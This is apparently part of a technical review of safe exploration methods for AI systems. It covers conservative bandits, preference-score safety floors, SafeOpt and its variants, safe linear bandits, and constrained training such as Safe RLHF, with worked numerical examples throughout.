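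Conversations are harder still, because a response affects what the user asks next. If an exploratory model persuades a user to adopt a bad plan in its second reply, the trusted model has to continue a conversation it would never have produced. Returning to the trusted model may therefore not rebuild the budget at once, as Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*.

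They define the floor by comparing the expected total reward of the policies the algorithm has run with that of running the trusted policy from the same starting point. They reject comparing the rewards actually received as too strict, since even the best policy could fail through bad luck, and comparing long-run averages as too loose, since an average doesn't reflect what happens along the way. If conversations have a fixed length and each starts afresh, their constraint is the bandit constraint with a whole conversation in place of a single response. Their main algorithm, though, relies on the assumption that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, which is false when an injury cannot be undone.

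The quality of free text is unlikely to be a weighted sum of known features. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, therefore allow any predictor whose errors have a known bound, including a neural network. They work with costs instead of rewards, and the total cost has to stay below $1+\alpha$ times the trusted policy's. Without a confidence set, their first algorithm adds up predicted costs and then adds a correction for prediction error,

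$$16\sqrt{m\left(R + \log(4/\delta)\right)},$$

where $m$ is the number of past exploratory rounds, $R$ is the bound on the predictor's excess error and $\delta$ sets the permitted probability of failure. If the sum in brackets is 10, the correction after 10,000 exploratory rounds is about 5,060, or 0.51 per round on a scale where no cost exceeds 1. After a million rounds it is 0.05 per round, so the test needs a very long history before it can tell a small loss from a large one.

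### Why the test fails on comparisons

All of these methods need a numerical reward for each choice. Preference collection provides none, and comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Deb and colleagues (2026) show what happens if one applies CLUCB's test anyway.

In their example, the learner has two responses to choose from in each round. A response is worth $0.5 + g u$ points, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $g = (1-\alpha)/4$, and the trusted model always gives the worse of the two. Whatever the learner shows is then at least as good as the trusted response, so it cannot break the floor. But CLUCB's test can't establish this:

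- With $\alpha = 0.05$, $g$ is 0.2375. Comparisons help the learner estimate $g$, but they never reveal the 0.5, because both responses share it and it cancels.
- The confidence set therefore always includes the possibility that the shared part is zero, in which case no response is worth more than 0.2375.
- The floor requires at least 0.475 per round, so each exploratory round gets at most half the credit it needs, and further comparisons do not change this.

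CLUCB can make up the difference only by using the trusted model. As long as its confidence sets are valid, it does so in at least 47.5% of rounds, no matter how long it runs. Because the trusted response is the worse one, total regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

The failure occurs even if the learner knows the exact value of every trusted response. CLUCB adds those values to the total but does not use them to narrow its confidence set. Deb and colleagues note that this is a flaw in the unchanged test and does not prove that no similar test can work. If the test measured how far each pair lies above or below the trusted response, the shared part would cancel there too. But that repair still needs the trusted model's absolute scores, which cannot be inferred from people's choices.

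### The preference score

Deb and colleagues change what the floor measures. The preference score of a response is the probability that it would beat the best response available in that round:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(x,y^\star) - r(x,y)}}.$$

The best response scores exactly 0.5, because it would tie with itself, and every worse response scores less. A score of 0.45 means that a response is about 0.2 points behind the best. Adding 100 points to every response changes nothing. If $b_i$ is the trusted model's response in round $i$, and $y_i$ and $y_i'$ are the two responses shown, the constraint is

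$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \max\{s(y_i), s(y_i')\} \ge (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t} s(b_i) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

This does not guarantee absolute quality, because the best available response is only the best of the candidates for that prompt. If all of them are dangerous, the least dangerous may still score 0.5.

It also means that the same mistake uses less of the budget on some prompts than on others. Suppose both responses shown are 1 point worse than the trusted one. If the trusted response was the best available, they score 0.27 against a floor of 0.475, which takes 0.21 from the budget. If the candidates include a response 3 points better than the trusted one, the trusted response scores only 0.047 and the two responses shown score 0.018. The mistake then takes only 0.027 from the budget, even though the user gets the same bad answers.

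### Certifying a pair

MaxInP-BC, the first of Deb and colleagues' two algorithms, assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features. Each round runs as follows:

1. The algorithm fits the weights to all comparisons so far and keeps the promising responses, meaning those that the data have not shown to be worse than another.
2. Among these, it proposes the pair whose difference in score is most uncertain.
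3. It turns that uncertainty into a certificate $c$, an upper limit on how far any promising response can fall short of the best one.
4. It shows the pair if the budget would still be zero or more after adding $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{c}{4} - (1-\alpha)s(b)$.
5. Otherwise it falls back. It shows the trusted response together with the promising response whose comparison with it is most uncertain, and adds $\alpha s(b)$ to the budget.

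Step 3 works because the best response is always among the promising ones, as long as the confidence limits hold. The proposed pair has the most uncertain difference of any two promising responses, so that uncertainty limits how far each promising response can fall short of the best. Step 4 then uses the fact that a response at most $c$ points behind the best scores at least $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{c}{4}$. The calculation starts from the 0.5 that the best response is certain to have, so it requires no absolute score.

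If a trusted response scores 0.45 and $\alpha = 0.05$, the floor is 0.4275 per round, and each fallback adds 0.0225 to the budget. A candidate pair with a certificate of 0.5 has a guaranteed score of 0.375, so showing it reduces the budget by $0.4275 - 0.375 = 0.0525$. Two fallbacks add only 0.045, so an algorithm that starts with an empty budget needs three fallbacks before it can show the pair.

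| Certificate (points) | Guaranteed score | Change in budget | Fallbacks needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | +0.0725 | 0 |
| 0.29 | 0.4275 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.0525 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.1775 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.4275 | 19 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.9275 | 42 |

The last row shows that the method can be stricter than necessary. No score can be negative, and a response 4 points behind the best scores 0.018, so 19 fallbacks would be enough. Once the certificate drops to 0.29, exploration no longer needs fallbacks to offset it. The certificate normally shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but if it stayed at 0.5, the algorithm would need seven fallbacks for every three candidate pairs.

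An operator rarely knows the trusted model's preference score on each prompt, and an average win rate isn't enough because the bounds have to hold on every prompt. But the algorithm also works if the operator knows only how far the trusted response can be from the best one. It then uses the worst-case score in each calculation: 0.5 when it computes the floor for a candidate pair, and the lowest possible score when it credits a fallback. If that lowest score is 0.45, the pair with a certificate of 0.5 needs five fallbacks instead of three.

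### Why the fallbacks stop

In a conservative bandit with numerical rewards, the algorithm falls back by showing the trusted option alone. Deb and colleagues instead pair the trusted response with an informative partner. Comparing the trusted response with itself would give a random result, so the algorithm would learn nothing in the rounds when it is too uncertain to explore.

The partner is guaranteed to be useful. Suppose the algorithm has just rejected the pair of responses A and B because it is too uncertain about the difference between them. That uncertainty is at most the sum of two others: the uncertainty about A against the trusted response and the uncertainty about the trusted response against B. At least one of these two comparisons is therefore at least half as uncertain as the rejected pair. The fallback shows a comparison at least as uncertain as either, so it also has at least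 half of the original uncertainty.

The number of fallbacks is finite because the budget grows faster than the certificates. Apart from the deduction for its certificate, every round adds at least $\alpha \underline{s}$ to the budget, where $\underline{s}$ is the lowest score the trusted response can have. After $t$ rounds these credits come to at least $\alpha \underline{s}\, t$. The certificates over the same rounds add up to at most some $G(t)$, which grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt{t}$, and the algorithm deducts at most a quarter of them. It can therefore reject a pair in round $t$ only if

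$$4\alpha \underline{s}\, t < G(t).$$

The left side eventually exceeds the right and stays larger. If $G(t)$ were $10\sqrt{t}$, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\underline{s} = 0.45$, the last possible fallback would come at about round 12,300. Halving $\alpha$ would postpone it to about round 49,400. Realistic values of $G$ can be much larger, so fallbacks may remain possible for millions of rounds.

### Beyond weighted sums

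Deb and colleagues' other algorithm, BTIGW-BC, replaces the weighted sum with any predictor of comparisons whose total error grows more slowly than the number of rounds. They could not simply reuse the correction from their 2025 paper, because a predictor can be accurate on every observed comparison and still give the wrong preference scores.

Their counterexample has two equally good responses. The predictor correctly predicts a tie between them, but it scores both at 0.4, the same as the trusted response, when their true score is 0.25. With $\alpha = 0.25$ the floor is 0.3, so the pair seems to meet the floor but doesn't. Showing the pair 1,000 times never exposes the mistake, and the algorithm overestimates its total score by 150. Comparing either response with the trusted one would expose it, since the predictor predicts a tie but the trusted response wins two times in three.

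A guarantee therefore has to depend on which pairs the algorithm shows. BTIGW-BC draws each response at random, and the further a response is predicted to lie behind the favourite, the less likely it is to be drawn. With $K$ candidates and a parameter $\gamma$ that generally rises as data accumulate, the probability of drawing any response other than the favourite is

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{K + \gamma\,(\text{predicted gap})}.$$

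With 16 candidates and $\gamma = 100$, a response that ties with the favourite has a 6.3% chance of being shown, and one that is a point behind has a 0.9% chance. The chance never reaches zero, even for a response with a terrible predicted score.

With random draws, the algorithm can't certify each pair in advance, so it certifies the running total. In the same example, each candidate round adds a credit of 0.0725 and each fallback adds 0.0225. The algorithm shows a candidate pair only if the total credit is at least a quarter of an upper limit on its total regret so far. Otherwise it shows the trusted response with one random draw. That draw may be the trusted response itself, so here a single fallback can be uninformative, but the number of fallbacks is again finite.

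### What the floor permits

These algorithms work as promised, and neither fell below the floor in Deb and colleagues' simulations. But a floor on total performance only weakly limits harm.

Suppose a system runs for a million rounds, the trusted response always scores 0.45 and $\alpha$ is 0.05. If the system otherwise matches the trusted model, the floor permits 50,000 rounds in which even the better response scores near zero. These rounds can be consecutive. After a million rounds at the trusted model's level, the budget is 22,500, which would cover more than 52,000 of them in a row. If the system otherwise always shows the best response, the permitted number among the million rises from 50,000 to 145,000, because the floor lets better responses for some people offset worse responses for others.

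Neither algorithm would deliberately use its budget in this way. MaxInP-BC drops a response once the data show that another is better. An unfamiliar kind of prompt is a more likely problem. The certificate depends on the prompt, so it can be large for a rare medical question even when it is close to zero for everything else. If the system has built up a surplus on millions of other users' requests for recipes and emails, the test lets it show two highly uncertain responses to the person asking the medical question, who then takes the risk.

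If an operator kept the method but replaced preference with safety, the result would depend heavily on whether $\alpha$ applied to safety or to harm. If the trusted model is safe in 99.9% of its responses, 95% of that is 94.9%, so the harm rate could rise from 0.1% to 5.1%. The cost version in Deb and colleagues' 2025 paper would cap it at $1.05 \times 0.1\%$, or 0.105%. This limit is much better but leaves very little room to explore. Each trusted round would add only 0.00005 to the budget, so a response whose probability of harm could be as high as 1 would have to wait for about 20,000 trusted rounds. Either version also needs someone to observe the harm, which a preference score does not measure. A response that injures people can still score 0.5 and add to the budget if they like it.

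### The worse response in each pair

The constraint counts only the better of the two responses, although the user reads both. Deb and colleagues give a practical reason for this. Any pair that contains the trusted response then meets the floor, so the algorithm can choose the other response purely for information, which keeps it learning during fallbacks. They also worry specifically about users losing trust in a system that repeatedly offers them two poor options.

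That seems reasonable for film recommendations, where a viewer who sees one good suggestion and one bad one ignores the bad one and loses a few seconds. With advice, the rule makes the supposedly safe action risky, because the algorithm falls back when its estimates are most uncertain and then shows the promising response whose quality relative to the trusted one is least certain. In the worked example, users see eight responses across three fallbacks and one candidate pair, and five of the eight are exploratory. If a fallback partner scored near zero, the budget would still rise by 0.0225. Counting the average of the two responses would instead reduce it by about 0.20, and counting the worse one would reduce it by about 0.43.

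The Bradley–Terry model, on which the whole method rests, implies that people often won't follow the better response. If the partner is 1 point worse than the trusted response, the model predicts that the user prefers it 27% of the time. The trusted response scores 0.45 and the partner 0.23, so the response the user prefers has an expected score of 0.39. If people act on the response they choose, this fallback therefore falls below the floor of 0.4275.

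Deb and colleagues leave open a stricter version, in which every pair would have to meet the floor on its own. This would stop the system from using a surplus from earlier pairs to justify showing someone else a pair below the floor. A pair that includes the trusted response would still pass automatically, so the rule would not protect the reader of a fallback pair unless it also counted the worse response.

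Requiring both responses to meet the floor would close that gap, and Deb and colleagues give a formula for a lower limit on the score of a single response. But the requirement is hard to meet at first. With a trusted score of 0.45 and $\alpha = 0.05$, a response may be at most 0.09 points worse than the trusted one. Before the algorithm has any data, it can guarantee this only for responses so similar to the trusted one that their scores can hardly differ. It would have to start with those and gradually try less similar ones, or learn from comparisons judged by someone other than a live user.

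## Safe Bayesian optimization and limits that hold in every round

Safe Bayesian optimization starts with choices known to be safe and gradually tries less similar ones. The system may try a choice only after certifying that the choice is safe, no matter how large a surplus the system has built up in earlier rounds.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind. One of the paper's applications is electrical stimulation of injured spinal cords, where a bad setting can be painful, so physicians can't try settings at random. They can instead start from a setting that the patient tolerates and vary it slightly.

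### Gaussian processes

To certify an untried choice, the algorithm has to infer its safety from the choices it has already tried. It models the safety of choice $x$ as a function $f(x)$ and uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Under this distribution, the values of $f$ at any set of choices are jointly normal, and a formula called the kernel determines how strongly the values at two choices are correlated. The correlation typically falls as the choices get farther apart.

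Suppose that before any tests every value has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, test noise has a variance of 0.01, and the first test gives 0.5. For a nearby choice with a correlation of 0.9, the estimate rises to 0.45 and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.44. For a distant choice with a correlation of 0.1, the estimate rises only to 0.05 and the standard deviation hardly changes.

The algorithm then sets confidence limits at $\mu(x) \pm \beta\,\sigma(x)$, where $\mu$ is the estimate, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\beta$ a multiplier. $\beta$ must be large enough that, with high probability, the true function stays within the limits for every choice and in every round.

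### How SafeOpt certifies a choice

SafeOpt also assumes that safety changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, where $L$ is called the Lipschitz constant. If $\ell(x)$ is the lower limit at a certified choice and $h$ is the safety threshold, SafeOpt certifies every choice $x'$ for which

$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two.

Suppose the choices lie on a line and the true safety of the choice at position 0 is 0.5 above the threshold. After a few noisy tests, the lower limit on its safety is 0.3 above the threshold. If $L$ is 2, safety can't fall to the threshold within a distance of $0.3/2 = 0.15$, so SafeOpt certifies every choice from −0.15 to 0.15. More tests at 0 could raise the lower limit towards 0.5 and extend the region to at most 0.25. To go further, the algorithm has to test one of the newly certified choices. If the lower limit at 0.15 is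 then 0.4 above the threshold, the region extends to 0.35.

Each round runs as follows:

1. SafeOpt updates the confidence limits and certifies whatever it now can.
2. It finds the expanders, the certified choices that might enlarge the safe region. A choice is an expander if its upper limit, taken as its true value, would certify something new. With an upper limit of 0.7, the choice at 0 could certify choices as far away as 0.35, so it is an expander while the region ends at 0.15.
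3. It finds the maximizers, the certified choices that might still be the best. Their upper limits are at least as high as the highest lower limit in the region.
4. It tries the expander or maximizer with the widest gap between its limits.

The expanders are necessary because choices at the edge of the safe region are often mediocre, and an algorithm that searches only for the best certified choice would rarely test them. In Sui and colleagues' simulations, a variant without expanders sometimes got stuck at a local optimum. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) presents an algorithm that expands the safe region in one stage and optimizes within it in the next.

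If the assumptions hold, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every choice in the run is safe, and SafeOpt eventually comes as close as desired to the best choice it can safely reach. In a test on film ratings, Sui and colleagues set the threshold at the average rating and started the search for one user from *Return of the Jedi*. SafeOpt's first four suggestions, from *The Empire Strikes Back* to *Heavy Metal*, all scored above the threshold. The fourth suggestion from an ordinary optimistic algorithm, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below it.

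### Safe regions that SafeOpt never reaches

Suppose everything up to position 0.6 is safe, everything between 0.6 and 0.7 is unsafe, and the best choice of all is at 1. SafeOpt will never try it. Take any safe choice $x$ on the near side, an unsafe choice $u$ in the gap and a target $x'$ on the far side. Because $f(u)$ is below $h$ and safety changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, $f(x)$ must be below $h + L\,d(x,u)$. The target is even further away than $u$, so

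$$f(x) - L\,d(x,x') < h,$$

and the certificate fails even if the algorithm knows $f(x)$ exactly. More data cannot help. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best choice it can reach, which may be much worse than the best safe choice.

A chatbot's refusal to discuss a medicine may be safe, and so may a complete answer with the dose, the maximum and the warnings, but an answer with the dose and no warnings may not be. If SafeOpt can reach complete answers only by trying incomplete ones, the chatbot will keep refusing.

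*GoSafe* (2021) extends SafeOpt to search for the global optimum in robot control, where a backup controller can take over if an experiment starts to go wrong. A chatbot can stop a response halfway, but it can't take back what the user has already read.

### Choosing tests for what they reveal about safety

The Lipschitz constant is hard to know in advance. If the operator sets it too low, SafeOpt certifies unsafe choices, and if it is too high, the certified region barely grows. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) avoid the constant in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*. Their algorithm certifies a choice if the Gaussian process's lower limit for it is above the threshold, so only the kernel relates one choice to another.

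They also select tests differently. Testing $x$ when its confidence interval is wide gives information about $x$, but not necessarily about whether anything else is safe. So for each certified $x$ and each other choice $z$, they calculate how much a test of $x$ should reduce the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of whether $z$ is safe. This entropy is 0.69 when the chance that $z$ is unsafe is 50%, and 0.20 when that chance is 5% or 95%. A test expected to move the chance from 50% to either of those values therefore has an expected reduction of 0.49. The algorithm compares the best such test with the one that would reveal most about the optimum, and runs whichever is more informative.

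This calculation also accounts for noise, unlike SafeOpt's selection rule. If judgments about legal advice are much less reliable than judgments about cooking, a test on legal advice provides less information, and the algorithm can look for a better test.

In 50 simulated runs, the algorithm broke the safety constraint about as rarely as SafeOpt and hundreds of times less often than an unconstrained method. But Bottero and colleagues acknowledge that the correct multiplier $\beta$ is generally hard to estimate, and that people usually use a constant instead.

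### The missing confidence bounds

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that this substitution removes the guarantee. In the theory, a standard choice of multiplier is

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \log(1/\delta)\right)},$$

where $R$ describes the noise and $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most that $t-1$ tests could reveal about the function. $B$ is an upper bound on the function's norm, which roughly measures how strongly it varies by the standards of the kernel. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a value for $B$ from realistic knowledge of a practical problem. As far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants used a heuristic, such as setting $\beta$ to 2, 3 or 4.

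To test whether this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a true norm of 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each function. Final performance is the function's value at the algorithm's final choice, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0 and the true maximum is 1.

| Algorithm | Runs with an unsafe choice | Same, on the worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
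|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta = 2$ | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 2.5$ (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 10$ (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 20$ (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The versions with a stated $B$ should fail in at most 1% of runs. With $B$ too low, the failure rate on the worst function was 13 times that limit. Setting $B$ very high for safety isn't a good solution either, because at twice the correct value most runs never got started. An operator also can't find a good multiplier by trial and error, because each error is an unsafe choice of the kind the method is supposed to prevent.

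I think this is the most important practical criticism of SafeOpt, though the functions are artificial and the failure rates in the table are weak evidence of how often a real application would fail.

### LoSBO

Fiedler and colleagues' own algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), takes safety out of the hands of the Gaussian process. It assumes a known Lipschitz constant $L$ and a known limit $E$ on the noise in any one test. If a test of $x$ gives the result $y$, LoSBO certifies every $x'$ for which

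$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

The guarantee holds because the true value $f(x)$ is at least $y - E$, and $f(x')$ is at most $L\,d(x,x')$ lower, so $f(x')$ is at least $h$. If a result is 0.5 above the threshold, $E$ is 0.1 and $L$ is 2, LoSBO certifies every point within a distance of 0.2 from $x$.

The Gaussian process now only decides which certified choice to try next. A bad model can slow the search but can't make it unsafe, so operators can freely tune $\beta$. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, the guarantee is certain rather than probable. However, LoSBO has no proof that it will explore the whole reachable region, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it doesn't in some pathological cases.

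A limit on noise is reasonable for a sensor but not for a yes-or-no report of harm. Suppose a test gives 1 if a response did no harm and 0 if it did, and $f$ is the probability of no harm, with a floor of 0.81. A response exactly at the floor usually gives a 1, which is 0.19 above its true value, so the noise limit $E$ must be at least 0.19. Even a result of 1 then certifies only that $f$ is at least $1 - 0.19 = 0.81$, which equals the floor and leaves no margin for certifying any other response.

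Averaging many reports on the same response helps only if the operator goes back to a probabilistic guarantee. By a standard bound, the operator needs about 900 independent reports to be 99% confident that the average overstates the response's safety by at most 0.05.

### Accepting a fixed rate of violations

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) assumes nothing about the safety function, not even smoothness. The method still needs one choice known to be safe. The operator also has to accept some unsafe choices, but their share over the run stays at or below a rate $\alpha$ above zero that the operator sets. If the safety feedback is noisy, this bound holds with a chosen probability, given a known limit on how likely large errors in the feedback are.

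Online conformal prediction makes this possible by using feedback on past decisions to correct the system's uncertainty estimates. If choices it classified as safe turn out to be unsafe, the system becomes more cautious.

With $\alpha = 0.05$, 50 of 1,000 choices can be unsafe. The guarantee doesn't restrict which 50, so it no longer limits the risk in each round. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that tests new drugs on patients and aims to limit the number of molecules with side effects. This aim is sensible for the company but offers little to a patient who receives one of those molecules.

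### Linear bandits and mixing

Safe linear bandits replace smoothness with the assumption that rewards and safety are weighted sums of known features. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, begin with an upper limit on the size of the unknown weights. Any action with small enough features is then safe whatever the weights are, and their algorithm first chooses among such actions at random. Once it has estimated the weights, it certifies an action only if the action is safe under every set of weights compatible with the data. Among the certified actions, it picks the most promising. (The caution can add to regret, especially if the best action lies right at the safety limit.)

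This works if actions can be scaled down, as when a power company makes a smaller change to electricity demand. A chatbot's responses can't be scaled down in this way.

Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, start instead from a baseline action whose expected reward has a known lower limit. When their algorithm explores, it mixes the baseline action $x_b$ with a random one, $\zeta$:

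$$x = (1-\rho)\,x_b + \rho\,\zeta.$$

Because rewards are linear, a mixture that puts weight $1-\rho$ on the baseline action and $\rho$ on a random action has an expected reward equal to the same weighted average of their expected rewards. If the baseline's expected safety is 0.90, the floor is 0.81 and the random action's safety could be as low as 0, $0.90(1-\rho)$ must be at least 0.81, so $\rho$ can be at most 0.1. The random part is necessary because the algorithm would learn nothing about the weights of features the baseline action lacks by repeating that action. As the algorithm learns, it certifies better actions, which can replace the original baseline in the mixture.

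The gap between the baseline of 0.90 and the floor of 0.81 limits exploration in each round. Unlike the safety budget of a conservative bandit, this gap doesn't grow, so an algorithm that has matched the baseline for a million rounds can still fall only 0.09 below it in the next. Any algorithm that meets the floor in every round also meets it cumulatively.

Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, use the same kind of mixture with a baseline action that can change from round to round. They prove that the number of rounds in which their algorithm uses the mixture grows only with the logarithm of the total number of rounds, whereas Khezeli and Bitar's bound grows with the square root. For a million rounds, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000, but each bound also multiplies these by constants that may be large.

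### What mixing means for a language model

Some treatments can be physically mixed, so that each patient receives mostly the usual treatment and a little of something else. A system that uses language models has to choose between policies at random instead. With $\rho = 0.1$, it uses the trusted model 90% of the time and an exploratory policy 10% of the time. Every user's expected safety is at least 0.81 before the random choice, but one user in ten then gets a response that nobody has certified.

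The per-round guarantee therefore holds if the choice is the lottery, but if the choice is the response drawn from it, the guarantee fails whenever that response is exploratory and unsafe. A stricter floor makes such failures rarer but doesn't eliminate them. If the trusted model's harm rate is 0.1% and the operator permits 0.2%, $\rho$ can be about 0.1%, so about 1,000 in a million users would still get an uncertified response.

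If the system instead mixed the two policies' probabilities for each word, a 100-word response would have a $0.9^{100}$, or 0.003%, chance of coming entirely from the trusted model. Almost every response would combine the two, and its expected safety would no longer be a weighted average of the two policies' expected safety, so the calculation behind the guarantee would not apply.

Moradipari and colleagues write that, in a clinical trial, their constraint means the experimentation "does not cause harm to any single patient's health". This claim is too strong even without a lottery, because the constraint limits the expected effect of each treatment, and a patient can still react badly to a treatment that is good on average.

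### Is harm smooth in text?

SafeOpt needs a space in which nearby choices have similar safety. Responses don't form such a space when distance is the number of words that differ. For example, removing "not" from "do not take this with alcohol" changes one word and reverses the advice. If this lowers the response's safety from 0.99 to 0.05, $L$ has to be at least 0.94 per word. With a floor of 0.81, the original response has a margin of 0.18, so SafeOpt can use it to certify only responses within $0.18/0.94 = 0.19$ words. No other response is that close, so SafeOpt would never leave its starting set.

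One could instead measure distance between embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings usually lie close together. Sui and colleagues did something similar when they tested SafeOpt on films. They represented each film by 20 numbers derived from other users' ratings, so films with similar numbers tended to get similar ratings. For harm, an embedding would have to separate "5 mg" from "50 mg" as reliably as it separates two unrelated topics. If it gives a safe and an unsafe response nearly the same numbers, $L$ has to be very large, and if the numbers are identical, no value of $L$ is large enough.

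An operator could check an embedding before using it by estimating $L$ from experiments. Fiedler and colleagues point out that these experiments must themselves be safe, which rules them out for a robot that might crash. Text is easier to test safely, because paid annotators can judge thousands of pairs of similar responses without anyone following the advice. But a certificate needs an upper bound on $L$, and the steepest change the annotators find gives only a lower bound, because an untested pair might be steeper.

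*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a geometric framework for learning and enforcing safety constraints, which gives some support to the idea that safety has a useful geometry in these models. But a boundary that separates safe examples from unsafe ones doesn't limit how quickly safety can change between them.

Embeddings also tend to have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. SafeOpt usually works on a grid of choices, which Fiedler and colleagues describe as impractical beyond about three dimensions. Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) tried SafeOpt on a problem with 1,000 dimensions in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, where it could not expand the safe region. Their method compresses the space first, and its guarantee requires the compression to preserve distances. It also accepts a lower probability of safety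 for each choice and may even try a choice because that choice's upper limit is above the threshold. In simulation, 81% of its choices were safe, compared with 77% or 78% for the other methods.

Wei and colleagues also used the method over a month to adjust spinal stimulation in a paralysed patient. In 504 trials, only three settings were rated unsafe, and none caused pain or physical damage. The result is encouraging, but clinical knowledge had already restricted the settings, and the team had checked how well the compression preserved distances. Nobody has an equally good description of which language model responses are similarly harmful.

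Prompts raise a different problem, because users choose them. A certificate for one prompt would have to extend to similar ones, but a question about a 9 kg child can differ by a single character from one about a 90 kg adult.

### Settings instead of responses

SafeOpt fits much better if each choice is a setting of the whole system. Examples are the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, and the share $w$ of prompts that a new policy answers in place of the trusted model. Spaces of such settings have only a few dimensions, and small changes in a setting generally cause small changes in average harm.

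For the share $w$, the operator even knows a valid Lipschitz constant. If the trusted model's expected safety is $s_0$ and the new policy's is $s_1$, then

$$f(w) = (1-w)\,s_0 + w\,s_1.$$

Since $s_1$ can't be below 0, safety falls by at most $s_0$ per unit of $w$. With $s_0 = 0.90$ and a floor of 0.81, the operator can certify any share up to $0.09/0.90 = 10\%$, the same limit as for the lottery. If tests at 10% then show that the new policy's safety is at least 0.70, the operator can certify a share of 45%.

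But this certificate covers only the policy's average behavior, so it would still be valid if the new policy were excellent on most prompts and dangerous on a few. SafeOpt's smoothness assumption is plausible for settings, but certifying a setting guarantees only this kind of average. Protecting the person reading would require certifying individual responses, and for text the smoothness assumption is implausible at that level.

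### Attempts with language models

Nobody seems to have applied SafeOpt itself to a language model, but Bayesian optimization over text is possible. In *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025) search large unstructured spaces by fine-tuning a language model to produce candidates in proportion to their chance of being the best. Andreas Krause, who co-invented SafeOpt, is a co-author, but the method is designed to find high rewards efficiently, not to ensure safety.

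A preferential version of SafeOpt, which would learn from comparisons instead of numerical scores, would face the same problem that ruled out the standard conservative test, because comparisons don't measure absolute levels. The operator would need either separate information about harm or a definition of safety relative to a response already known to be safe.

The closest work so far provides policy-level guarantees. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) limits the size of each training update using confidence bounds on the constraint margin, the amount by which a policy's expected safety exceeds the required threshold. In tests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, the estimated margin stayed positive throughout 300 updates in each of three runs, though its minimum was only 0.025. With a competing method, 43.5% of the policies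 had negative estimated margins.

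## Training under a harm constraint, from Safe RLHF to safe exploration

A company that can't certify each response can still limit how much harm its model does on average. Many researchers define the goal of safe training as finding the most helpful policy whose expected harm stays below a stated limit. If training instead added helpfulness and safety into a single score, a large enough gain in helpfulness could offset any amount of harm.

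### The constrained problem

The usual framework is a constrained Markov decision process. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the model's next response, and the user's reply leads to the next state. Each response has a helpfulness $r$ and a safety $g$, both between 0 and 1. A discount factor $\gamma$ gives later responses less weight, so the total safety of a conversation is $g_0 + \gamma g_1 + \gamma^2 g_2 + \dots$. If $V_r(\pi)$ and $V_g(\pi)$ are the expected totals under policy $\pi$, the problem is

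$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_g(\pi) \ge b.$$

The constraint margin is $V_g(\pi) - b$, and a policy is feasible if its margin is not negative. If each conversation has a single response and $g$ is either 0 (harmful) or 1 (harmless), setting $b$ to 0.99 caps the harm rate at 1%. An operator can also set several constraints, one for each kind of harm.

Discounting simplifies the mathematics but is an odd choice for safety. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a harmful eleventh response counts only 35% as much as a harmful first one, though it may hurt the user just as badly.

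### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this framework to language models. Paid annotators first labeled each response as safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then compared responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, a detailed answer to a question about how to become a serial killer can rank higher than another response on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness.

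A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons, as in ordinary RLHF. A separate cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the labels. The labels train it to score harmful responses above 0 and harmless ones below, which sets a zero point that comparisons can't. Each label works like a comparison with an imaginary response exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

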